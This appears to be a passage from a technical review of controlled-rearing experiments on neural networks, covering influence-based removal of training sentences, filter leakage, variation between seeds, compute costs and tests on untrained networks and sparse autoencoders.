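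They also ranked training samples for induction heads in two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The top samples looked more abstract than those for the Pythia models and included phrase templates with changing words and tables of months and values. They did not retrain either OLMo model, because of the cost, so nobody knows whether removing these samples would delay the formation of induction heads. The causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million weights.

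The same caution applies to their rankings for features. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. The top training samples for a feature that responds to LaTeX contained LaTeX. This makes sense, but a search for the text that most activates the feature could have given the same result. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the method from single components to a set of rules over many such features, so researchers can trace a behaviour without knowing its circuit.

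### Finding indirect evidence for grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to look for the sentences that Patil and colleagues had left unidentified. They measured behaviour instead of attention heads, but they retrained from scratch. They used the same Wikipedia corpus, grammatical phenomena and transformer design as Patil and colleagues. Their five reference models started from different random weights but saw the data in the same order.

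Accuracy on minimal pairs can't serve as f, because it jumps when the model changes its mind about a pair and is flat everywhere else. The researchers therefore used a smooth loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(m)

Here m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The influence of a change in m is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.007 when m is 5. The scores therefore give more weight to training sentences that affect pairs the model gets wrong or only just gets right. The researchers also divided each sentence's score by a measure of its gradient's size, to stop a few sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking.

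They scored all 2.4 million training sentences for each phenomenon, set aside any that Patil's filter would count as direct evidence, and selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then removed these sentences and retrained with the same initial weights and data order as the matching reference model. They measured the effect on minimal pairs that had not been used in the scoring.

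One control removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Another removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to a standard search-engine score. With some smaller checks, this meant training 270 altered models.

The table gives average accuracy for eight of the phenomena. Each row shows one example pair, though some phenomena have several types. The extra loss is the gap in accuracy between removing random sentences and removing influential ones. Dai and colleagues left out pairs containing words their models didn't know, so the reference scores differ from those that Patil and colleagues reported.

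| Example pair (grammatical first) | Reference | Random removed | Similar words removed | Influential removed | Extra loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| There aren't many / all lights darkening | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% | 4.4 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 9.7 |
| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 94.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 82.7% | 11.7 |
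| No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% | 32.4 |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
| Should I / I should ever join | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% | 29.3 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |

Removing the influential sentences did more harm than removing random ones for all fifteen phenomena in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 points. Removing sentences with similar words usually made little difference, so shared vocabulary can't explain the effect. It may have played some part in questions like "Should I ever join?", though.

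The harm was also fairly specific. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3 points. Related phenomena affected each other more. For example, the two kinds of agreement in "this mouse" and "these gray books" shared 38 per cent of their influential sentences, and removing the sentences for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

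### Direct evidence and structure

Only five phenomena had at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence. For those five, the researchers removed 60,000 of these sentences at random as a further control, which lowered accuracy less than removing the influential indirect evidence did. For "a sketch of lights", accuracy stayed at 90.0 per cent after the random removal, compared with 80.4 per cent after the influential indirect evidence was removed.

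The comparison does not show that indirect evidence matters more, because it sets randomly chosen direct evidence against the most influential indirect evidence. For "a sketch of lights", it also left 87 per cent of the direct evidence in place. Direct evidence is overrepresented among the most influential sentences. For sentences like "there aren't many lights", it makes up only 1.2 per cent of the corpus, but 90 per cent of the 100 most influential sentences and 15 per cent of the top 60,000. Removing the most influential direct sentences would have made a fairer control.

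The main experiment also left all the direct evidence in the corpus. It shows that the influential sentences help a model that also has direct evidence. It doesn't show that they explain how Patil's models managed without it. To test that, a researcher would have to remove both kinds of evidence and compare the result with that of removing only the direct evidence. Misra and Mahowald's results give a reason to expect a difference, since related phrases mattered less to their models when the construction itself was present.

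To find out what the influential sentences had in common, Dai and colleagues split each of Patil's filters into its conditions and calculated the fraction of the structural conditions that a sentence met. For example, one test pair is "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence with "itself". The filter for this pair requires a word like "themselves" whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" meets the first condition but not the second, so it scores one half.

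This structural score could vary for eleven of the phenomena. In all eleven, it was higher for the influential sentences than for the matched random ones, by a median factor of 4.7. Similarity in vocabulary was only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high for the influential sentences as for the random ones. Influential sentences thus tend to contain part of the structure being tested, as linguists would expect of indirect evidence. But the measure can detect only structures that the filters already mention, so it can't reveal new ones.

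Some of the influential sentences barely count as indirect evidence. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" has an ordinary plural noun after "those". It passed the filter only because the filter removes this construction for a fixed list of nouns that doesn't include "products". Influence scores also make leakage a greater concern, because any direct evidence that a filter misses is likely to rank near the top. The researchers did not check a sample of the selected sentences by hand, but they expect few leaks because Patil's filters were deliberately broad.

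### Why poorly learned constructions lost most

Extra losses were generally largest for the phenomena that the reference models had learned worst. Across the fifteen phenomena, the rank correlation between reference accuracy and extra loss was −0.78. Dai and colleagues infer that a barely learned phenomenon depends on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns.

Part of the correlation may come from measuring accuracy rather than margins. Suppose the margins m for one phenomenon average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and removing some sentences lowers every margin by 1. Accuracy falls from 99.9 to 97.7 per cent. If the average starts at 0.5 instead, the same change lowers accuracy from 69 to 31 per cent. Patil and colleagues also found that accuracy fell mainly where margins were small. Comparing the changes in each phenomenon's margins would show how much of the difference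 remains.

The amount of direct evidence probably matters too. In four of the five phenomena with the largest extra losses, direct evidence makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus. A model with so few direct examples has to rely more on other sentences, and it is also likely to learn the phenomenon badly. Reliance on other sentences explains the result for "only" better than poor learning does, because the reference models scored 82 per cent on it yet lost 42 points. The fifth phenomenon is the pair with "more than" and "at least". Its filter counts 7 per cent of the corpus as direct evidence, but that filter is broad and catches many ordinary comparisons.

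Some of the final scores are also too low to result from guessing. The models retrained for "It's herself who Karen criticized" got only 6 per cent of the pairs right, so they consistently preferred "It's herself who criticized Karen". The removed sentences may therefore have weakened a competing habit, such as expecting a verb straight after "who", rather than taught the models how "herself" works. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for badly learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences about the sentence templates used in the test. The test pairs can't rule this out, because they came from the same templates as the pairs used to choose which sentences to remove.

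## Confounds, variation between seeds, and cost

Dai and colleagues removed random sentences as well as influential ones because deleting any text can change a network. A difference between an altered-data network and its reference model can also come from a filter that misses some of the text it should remove, chance variation between seeds, or a reference model trained with a different recipe. Each of these problems has a remedy, but most remedies require more training runs.

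### Estimating leakage

A filter's recall is the share of true instances that it finds, and its precision is the share of its removals that are true instances. Together they give an estimate of leakage:

missed ≈ removed × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

Misra and Mahowald's search for phrases like "a beautiful five days" found 17 of 18 hand-labelled instances and 2,448 in the whole corpus. If all 2,448 were genuine and the search missed one instance for every 17 it found, as in the hand-labelled set, it missed about 144.

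Eighteen instances are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from 73 to 99.9 per cent, which corresponds to anywhere from 3 to about 920 missed instances. Misra and Mahowald's polluted-corpus control allowed for 300 missed instances, which is twice the central estimate but not an upper limit. A search that missed 300 would still find at least 17 of 18 about 40 per cent of the time. If the search found the same share of 360 hand-labelled instances, the range would narrow to roughly 90 to 230 missed instances. The sample should also be new, because a search refined repeatedly on labelled examples will score misleadingly well on them.

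Patil and colleagues checked their filters on the BLiMP test sentences, and the filters matched between 92.0 and 100 per cent of them. For sentences like "boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", the figure was 94.4 per cent, the same recall as 17 out of 18. This filter removed about 84,000 sentences from Wikipedia. If its recall there was the same and every sentence it removed contained the construction, it missed about 5,000. Filters with the same recall can leave 144 examples of a rare construction or thousands of a common one.

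Whether a leak matters depends on how many examples a network needs. An experimenter can test this by leaving in as many known examples as the filter probably missed, which roughly doubles the leak. If the score doesn't change, the leak is probably harmless. The test could mislead if the first few examples have most of the effect, so it is better to try several amounts.

### Collateral removal

Patil and colleagues' filter for prepositional phrases inside subjects deleted 18.5 per cent of all sentences, or about 565,000. Their final corpora all had the same number of sentences, but differed by up to 4.2 per cent in tokens because the filters often removed long sentences. From their figures, the sentences this filter removed averaged about 32 tokens, compared with 27 for the whole corpus. Removing the construction therefore also removed some of the network's exposure to long sentences.

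Models trained on corpora with fewer tokens had higher perplexity, with a correlation of about −0.97 between token count and perplexity for both architectures. But the effect was very small. Average perplexity rose only from 53.07 to 53.43 for the LSTMs and from 46.58 to 47.00 for the transformers.

Misra and Mahowald kept the filtered corpus at its original size by adding copies of other sentences, which works well when the filter removes little text. After a filter like the one for prepositional phrases, the copies would have to add 28 per cent to the remaining text, and a network may learn less from a second copy than from new text. Fresh text from the same source would be better, as long as it goes through the same filter.

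Removing equal numbers of tokens isn't enough to show whether an effect comes from the content of the deleted text, so Dai and colleagues matched their random removals to the targeted ones. For each influential sentence, they found the ten unused candidates of the same length with the closest average word frequency, and removed one of them at random.

The random removals took out only 2.5 per cent of the corpus, yet they changed average accuracy on individual phenomena by anywhere from −4.7 to +3.0 points. Without such a control, a 4-point drop on a single grammar test is therefore weak evidence that the deleted sentences mattered.

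A control that deletes random sentences leaves every construction in the corpus, while a filter may remove one entirely, so filters for other constructions are a useful second control. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on the tests that matched each filter. Averaged over all fifteen filters and all 67 BLiMP tests, it changed by only −0.39 points for LSTMs and +0.03 for transformers, so general damage to the models can't explain the 5-point losses.

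Removing less text is better still. *DECAF* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Rogers, 2025) describes a tool that stores a corpus and its grammatical annotations in linked databases. An experimenter can use it to delete a relative clause and keep the rest of the sentence, so "boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" becomes "boys suffer". The method suits optional parts of a sentence, but not a passive verb, which the sentence needs. It also depends on automatic annotations, so parsing errors will still cause leakage.

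### A fair reference model

Careful filtering is of little use if the reference model differs in other ways. Xu and colleagues compared their face-deprived AlexNet with a ready-made one trained on nearly twice as many images, which means nearly twice as many weight updates if both made the same number of passes through their data. A fair reference model would be a new AlexNet trained by the same procedure on the same number of categories (736), chosen without regard to faces, with about 900 images in each. Similarly, TypewriterLM should be compared with a model of the same design trained on 54 billion tokens of text from all periods, rather than with Llama.

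The retrained and reference models also have to be tested at matching points in training. Dai and colleagues tested each retrained model at the epoch (pass through the data) where its reference model had best predicted new text, which was between epochs 14 and 17 of 40. A retrained model might do best at a different epoch, so they repeated the analysis at each model's own best epoch and again after all 40. The median extra loss from removing influential sentences stayed at about 12 points.

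When the alteration makes a network worse in general, experimenters can't match everything, but they can report the change on the target test minus the change on unrelated tests of similar difficulty. If accuracy falls by 9 points on faces and by 7 on other categories about as large as the withheld one, only about 2 points of the drop are specific to faces.

### How much seeds matter

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, a masked language model, with different initial weights and data orders. They then trained small classifiers on each copy to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across the copies, at 62.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. But the correlation between each model's gender bias for 60 occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending mainly on the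 seed used for BERT, so a researcher with only one copy could have reported either almost no bias or a strong one.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) report an even larger spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On new examples like those in training, accuracy was always between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. A model that merely checks for shared words fails this test. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, although the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

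Variation between seeds matters for controlled rearing because a test on a withheld construction is by design unlike the training data. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, closer to controlled rearing, whose training sentences fitted two different rules. They trained 100 networks of each of six types. Some types chose the same rule every time, while in others some runs strongly preferred one rule and some the other. When a type splits like this, the average over seeds may not describe any actual network, so experimenters should report every run.

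Ordinary measures are more stable. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Scores were generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

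Chance-corrected agreement between models settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally likely options, where chance agreement is 25 per cent, this would mean that two models give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Two networks with equal accuracy can therefore differ on many of the questions even without an altered corpus.

Two of the ten largest models failed during training, with sudden jumps in error and a sharp fall in performance. If a fifth of such runs fail, an experiment with one run on each of two corpora has a 36 per cent chance of including at least one failure, though a rate based on ten runs is only a rough estimate. An experimenter should check the training curves and decide which runs to exclude before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to exclude a failed run only when its result is unwelcome.

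Some of the measured variation between seeds comes from the limited number of test questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on one test set. With unlimited similar questions, the estimated deviation was 0.21 points, so real differences in ability between runs made up about 7 per cent of the variance. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and 86 per cent of the variance was real. A larger test set would therefore remove most of the variation for the smaller model, but reducing the uncertainty for the larger one would take more runs.

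### Pairing runs

Giving each altered-data network the initial weights and data order of one reference model, as Dai and colleagues did, doesn't change the average effect, but it can make the estimate more precise. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and ρ is the correlation between partners, then

variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Suppose scores in both conditions have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. If the paired scores are uncorrelated, their differences have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the correlation is 0.8, that standard deviation falls to 1.9 points, and an unpaired experiment would need five times as many runs for the same precision.

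Data order can change the result, so it is worth matching. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained five small models on text in which sentences with feminine pronouns came early and those with masculine pronouns came late, and five more with the order reversed. The totals were balanced, but in sentences about occupations, each group assigned higher probability to the kind of pronoun that came later in its training.

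In the results that Dai and colleagues report, pairing reduced the total variance of the differences across all fifteen phenomena by only about 11 per cent. It helped with "only" and "ever", where accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points after random removal and 6.9 after influential removal. Differences between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 8.1 points, but the paired differences had one of 4.6. For seven of the phenomena, however, the paired differences varied more than differences between independent runs would be expected to.

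A likely reason is that deleting a sentence moves every later sentence forward, so the two networks soon train on different batches. An experimenter could keep the batches aligned by replacing each deleted sentence with a matched one, or by leaving the sentence in and masking its gradient, as Chen and colleagues did. Even then, small early differences can grow as training continues.

Pairing also permits a simple significance test. If the alteration has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and with n pairs all 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely. A one-sided sign-flip test finds the share of patterns whose average is at least as extreme as the observed one. The observed pattern is always one of those counted, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.125 with three pairs and about 0.031 with five.

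An exact paired test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with three pairs, however large the effect. Dai and colleagues had five reference models and obtained a p-value of 1/32, the lowest possible, by averaging over all phenomena. They would have needed nine pairs to test fifteen phenomena separately with the standard correction for multiple tests. A t-test has no such lower limit, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which nobody can check with only three pairs.

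Results can vary with the choice of test questions as well as the seed, so an analysis should account for both. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERTs from scratch on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". They also trained the 25 original models a little longer on the swapped text, and this second group had slightly more gender bias. To test the difference, they repeatedly resampled both the seeds and the 60 occupations with replacement and checked how often the difference changed sign, which gave p = 0.132. The evidence would have looked stronger if they had resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005) or only the occupations (p = 0.053).

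### Whether features recur across seeds

Before attributing a missing feature to the altered data, a researcher has to know whether it would appear in another network trained on ordinary data. Networks with similar scores can still have reached different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of McCoy's 100 models, in which those that relied on shared words and those that used syntax scored almost the same on ordinary questions. The two groups nevertheless lay in separate basins, meaning that a straight line from the weights of a model in one group to those of a model in the other passes through weights with higher error.

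The evidence from PolyPythias is more reassuring but less specific. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and names, gave similar results across seeds. But van der Wal and colleagues trained a new probe for each network, so their results show that the networks contain similar information but don't show whether they store it in matching features.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. The networks may still share features that are directions rather than single neurons, but the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find these directions also depend on a random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of the same Llama model shared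 only about 30 per cent of their features.

The remedy is to match features between several reference models first. If a feature has a counterpart in nine of ten reference models but in none of ten altered-data models, the altered data probably prevented it from forming. If it has a counterpart in only one of ten reference models, its absence from an altered-data model is not evidence that the altered data prevented it. Counting face-selective units avoids the matching problem, but the count still has to be compared with the range across several reference models.

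### The cost of a full experiment

A standard estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens processed

Training a network takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, compute the prediction, and the other four compute how to change the weights. The transformers that Patil and colleagues trained had about 67 million weights and made 40 passes through about 66 million tokens. One run therefore took about 6 × 67 million × 66 million × 40, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

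| Training | Runs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One 67-million-weight transformer | 1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| All transformers of Patil and colleagues (16 corpora, 5 seeds) | 80 | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| All models of Dai and colleagues | 275 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| One 6.9-billion-weight model on 550 billion tokens | 1 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same on two corpora with five seeds each | 10 | 2.3 × 10²³ |

The 6.9-billion-parameter model is the same size as the *Deep Ignorance* models and is trained on the same number of tokens. Training it once takes as many operations as running Dai and colleagues' experiment 78 times.

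The difference in cost is much smaller. Their 275 runs took about 5,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The operation count implies that the chips ran at under 2 per cent of their top speed, because small models with small batches can't keep them busy. At an assumed $2 an hour, the runs cost about $11,000, a third of the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues estimated for one 6.9-billion-weight model. Ten such models would cost about $350,000. Most university groups can't afford that, but van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 study that trained ten 7-billion-weight models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each.

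When many altered corpora share one set of reference models, training more reference models makes every comparison more precise. With fifteen altered corpora and five seeds each, raising the number of reference runs from five to twenty increases the total number of runs by 19 per cent and reduces the variance of each difference by 37.5 per cent, assuming unpaired runs with equal variance.

### Cheaper substitutes

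Using small models is the most common way to save compute. It preserves the logic of the experiment, since the models still train from scratch on the altered data, but the results may not carry over to larger models. In PolyPythias, the probes' scores rose and levelled off in much the same way at every size, with correlations between sizes averaging 0.94 to 0.99 for the three measures. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation combined all tasks and checkpoints. They would be high if every model simply improved during training and scored well on the same tasks. They also don't show that removing data has the same effect at every size.

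Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. However, in PolyPythias, models of every size below 410 million weights lost accuracy on some tasks later in training, probably because their internal representations were too narrow. A researcher might mistake such a decline for an effect of the altered data. The safest approach is to run the full design at two or three small sizes, then train one pair of larger models to see whether the effect continues in the same direction.

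**Short training windows.** Retraining on one stretch of the data takes little compute, but a network that has already seen the withheld phenomenon may have begun to learn it. Training from scratch and stopping early avoids this problem. In PolyPythias, the scores of probes for linguistic features approached their final levels by about step 10,000 of 143,000. A run that stopped there would cover much of the period in which these features form, with 7 per cent of the compute, but couldn't show whether they last. Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to use statistics of the weights to predict which of the largest models would end up performing badly, and needed at least 120,000 steps to do so reliably.

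The pronoun experiment allows a direct comparison between continued training from a checkpoint and training from scratch. The bias correlation averaged 0.42 in the original BERTs, 0.26 after 50,000 more steps on the swapped text, and 0.19 in the models trained on the swapped text throughout. Continued training therefore seems a very efficient way to change a tendency, since it achieved about 70 per cent of the reduction with 2.5 per cent as many steps. The remaining difference could be chance.

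Further training from a checkpoint may not be an adequate substitute for full retraining when the aim is to find where a feature came from. Training a checkpoint further without faces can show whether a face feature fades, but not whether it would have formed, because the initial weights already reflect the faces. Continued training also seems to give extra influence to whatever data comes last, since the models ended up favouring the most recent pronoun.

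Fine-tuning has the same limitation and often uses far less data, so it mostly shows how a network uses features it already has. Its results also vary between seeds, since all the variation in McCoy's 100 models came from fine-tuning. Influence functions avoid retraining, but they estimate the effect of small changes around the finished weights.

A true withholding experiment can start from a checkpoint if the training data before it never contained the phenomenon. An experimenter could move all sentences with the construction into the second half of training, train one network on the first half, and then continue copies of it with and without the construction. Training ten copies on different second halves takes as much compute as 5.5 full runs, instead of 10. However, the data order is unusual, and all the copies share the random seed used for the first half, so the experimenter would still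 have to repeat the whole design from several different starting seeds.

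## Why a feature can appear without its training evidence

Even with matched corpora and many seeds, a network may still have a feature after the experimenter removes the evidence for it from the training data. Transformers that had never seen the construction in "a beautiful five days" still judged it fairly well, and AlexNets trained without faces had one or two channels that were weakly selective for faces. These networks may have generalised from the data that remained, but there are three other explanations, and several can be true at once.

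One possible explanation is leakage, meaning that the filter missed some examples and the network learned from those. If so, the feature should weaken as the filter improves and strengthen when the experimenter puts known examples back.

The network's architecture may also favour the feature. If so, the feature should appear after training on almost any data, and perhaps before training, but it may be missing from a network with a different architecture.

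If the network learned the feature by generalising from indirect evidence, the feature should be absent from an untrained network and should weaken when the related examples are removed along with the direct evidence.

Finally, the measurement method may create the feature. For example, a probe trained on labelled faces can build a face detector from activations that encode only edges and colours. If so, the probe should do about as well on a network with random weights, and the feature should weaken or disappear when the researcher examines the network's units or outputs directly.

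A small loss after removal is consistent with all four explanations. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent. It might stay as high as 85 because the removal missed a few hundred sentences, because the architecture would reach 85 on any text, because related sentences taught the rule, or because a probe learned the rule from its own labels. The five-point drop measures what the removed examples added to whatever else contributed, but doesn't identify those other sources.

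### Five tests

If a measure finds the feature in an untrained network, neither leakage nor indirect evidence is needed to explain it, but the feature could still come from the prior or the instrument. For example, the untrained 34-layer network that beat the chicks had help from a probe that was given labelled examples of both objects.

A preference that comes from one architecture should disappear in a different one, but this test is weak if the two architectures are similar. AlexNet and ResNet-18, for example, are both convolutional networks, so a feature found in both could still come from their shared design.

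The experimenter can also replace the withheld pattern with an equally rare but unnatural scramble of it and test whether the network learns that. If a few leaked examples or an easy test explained the original success, the network should do at least as well on the scramble. The comparison also helps rule out a built-in bias. Nothing in an untrained transformer distinguishes "beautiful" from "five", so a consistent preference for one word order over the other must come from the data.

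Removing the suspected indirect evidence too is the most direct test of generalisation, but it deletes more data, so the experiment needs a matched random deletion as a control. If the score doesn't fall, the experimenter may have guessed the wrong source, or the network may have had other sources.

Baek and colleagues showed how much a classifier can add to a measurement. They trained one to detect faces using only the units of an untrained AlexNet that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs, and it did about as well as a classifier trained on the face-selective units. A classifier's success at detecting faces is therefore poor evidence that a network has face units. Sentence probabilities and the average responses of single channels avoid this problem because they can be measured without fitting a classifier.

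### The deep image prior

A negative result from an untrained network doesn't rule out an architectural prior, because the prior includes what a network finds easy to learn. The best-known demonstration is the deep image prior, which Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky described in 2018. They gave a convolutional network random weights and a fixed block of random noise as its input, then adjusted the weights to reproduce a single damaged photograph:

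minimise ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖² over θ

Here z is the noise, f_θ(z) is the picture the network produces with weights θ, and x₀ is the damaged photograph. With enough steps, the network reproduces the damage too, but it matches the edges and surfaces long before it matches the speckle, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture. To fill in missing pixels, the researchers computed the error only on the pixels they had. The network trained on no other photograph, so its tendency to produce natural-looking pictures must have come from its structure and the way it learned.

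Baek and colleagues cite this as a random network that reconstructs images "without any training". That is accurate only if training means learning from a collection of images, since the method changes the network's weights thousands of times. At the start, the network's output looks nothing like the photograph. The prior appears in the order in which the network learns things, so a test on the untrained network would have missed it.

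The result concerns local structure, such as smooth surfaces and repeated patterns. This makes it plausible that convolutional networks learn edges from almost any pictures, but gives no reason to expect a preference for faces.

### Two experiments put to the tests

The table applies the five tests to the language models that Misra and Mahowald trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days", and to the networks that Xu and colleagues trained without faces.

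| Test | Construction withheld | Faces withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Empty | Empty (another team tested random AlexNets with a different count) |
| Different architecture | Partly filled: simple word-sequence models scored 0%, but no other neural design | Partly filled: ResNet-18 gave similar accuracy, but no channel count |
| Unnatural variant | Networks learned the scramble less well than the unseen real order | Empty |
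| Indirect evidence removed too | The construction became less probable | Empty |
| No fitted classifier | Sentence probabilities, 47% correct | Two weakly selective channels out of 256 |

The empty cell for the construction matters little, because one can estimate the result. An untrained transformer gives every token nearly the same probability, so a phrase's SLOR score depends almost entirely on the average rarity of its words. Leaving out "a", a very common word, raises that average, so "beautiful five days" would score higher than "a beautiful five days" and the model would get almost every item wrong.

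The other results make leakage and an easy test unlikely as full explanations and support the explanation that the models learned from indirect evidence, but they don't show that the data alone was enough. Word-sequence models trained on the same text got nothing right, so something about transformers let them use phrases like "a few days" when judging "a beautiful five days". Training an LSTM on the same filtered corpus would show whether another kind of neural network can do this too.

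The case for faces is much weaker, with three empty cells. Nobody repeated the training without animal faces. For an unnatural variant, one could count the channels that respond most strongly to faces with the eyes below the mouth, or to another category missing from the training images, such as bowling pins.

The deprived network's good scores at recognising faces depend on a fitted classifier, which passed 43,264 activations through a layer of 4,096 units to 133 outputs, one for each person. The classifier has about 178 million weights, compared with about 2.5 million in the convolutional layers under test. Xu and colleagues also report that the network's face channels correspond to face regions in the human brain, but they fitted a separate regression for each point on the cortex. Both results need to be compared with the same analysis of a network with random weights.

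Measures that involve no fitting show less specialisation for faces in the deprived network. Its face channels were weakly selective, and photographs of faces activated about 16 more units in them than in the ordinary network's face channels. Xu and colleagues interpret the ordinary network's smaller number as a sign that experience with faces makes the response to them more efficient.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

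A sparse autoencoder is also a fitted instrument, with far more adjustable weights than an ordinary probe. It learns to rebuild a network's activations x from a long list of directions dⱼ:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ, with most zⱼ equal to zero

Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature of the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the directions would look less meaningful if the network had learned nothing.

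They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested the trained models, the same models at step 0, before any training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and the other randomised them too. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "the" got unrelated vectors.

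They fitted autoencoders on 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, they gave a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, passages that activated the feature and had it write a description. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it classify, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

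Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones across model sizes and layers, while the control scored far lower. How well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations followed broadly the same pattern. Heap and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so the remaining gap is hard to express as a single number. Fitting the autoencoders on a billion tokens or changing the number of directions gave similar results.

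The control helps explain why, because a random network still gives each token a consistent representation that the autoencoder can find. For the largest model, the autoencoder has 262,144 directions per layer, about five times the number of tokens in the vocabulary. One feature from a fully randomised model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", so an abstract-sounding description doesn't guarantee that the feature is abstract.

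To detect this difference, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary:

entropy = −Σ_w p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token w. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many tokens and were easy to describe.

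Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks create some of the structure that autoencoders find. They generated data from 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and passed both this data and structureless noise through a small random network. Autoencoders could represent the original structured data with far fewer active directions than the original noise. After both had passed through the network, the difference was small, because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely. So a random network may both preserve structure in its input and add some of its own, though it isn't known which matters more in the transformers.

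### How far the result goes

Despite this finding, sparse autoencoders may still detect things in trained networks that random ones lack, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim otherwise. Their paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but they later retitled it to fault the automated scores. They tested only one family of models and one source of text.

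Earlier work had found clearer differences between random and trained networks. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small random transformer yielded many single-token features, but that its other features made little sense. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much less about the position on a game board from random networks than from trained ones. These results are compatible with the new ones. A random network's single-token features score well on a test that rewards any easily described feature, but working out a board position requires combining many moves.

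The comparison also depends on which kind of random network is used. On some measures, models with reshuffled weight statistics resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 models did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. A controlled-rearing experiment should therefore include both kinds of random network.

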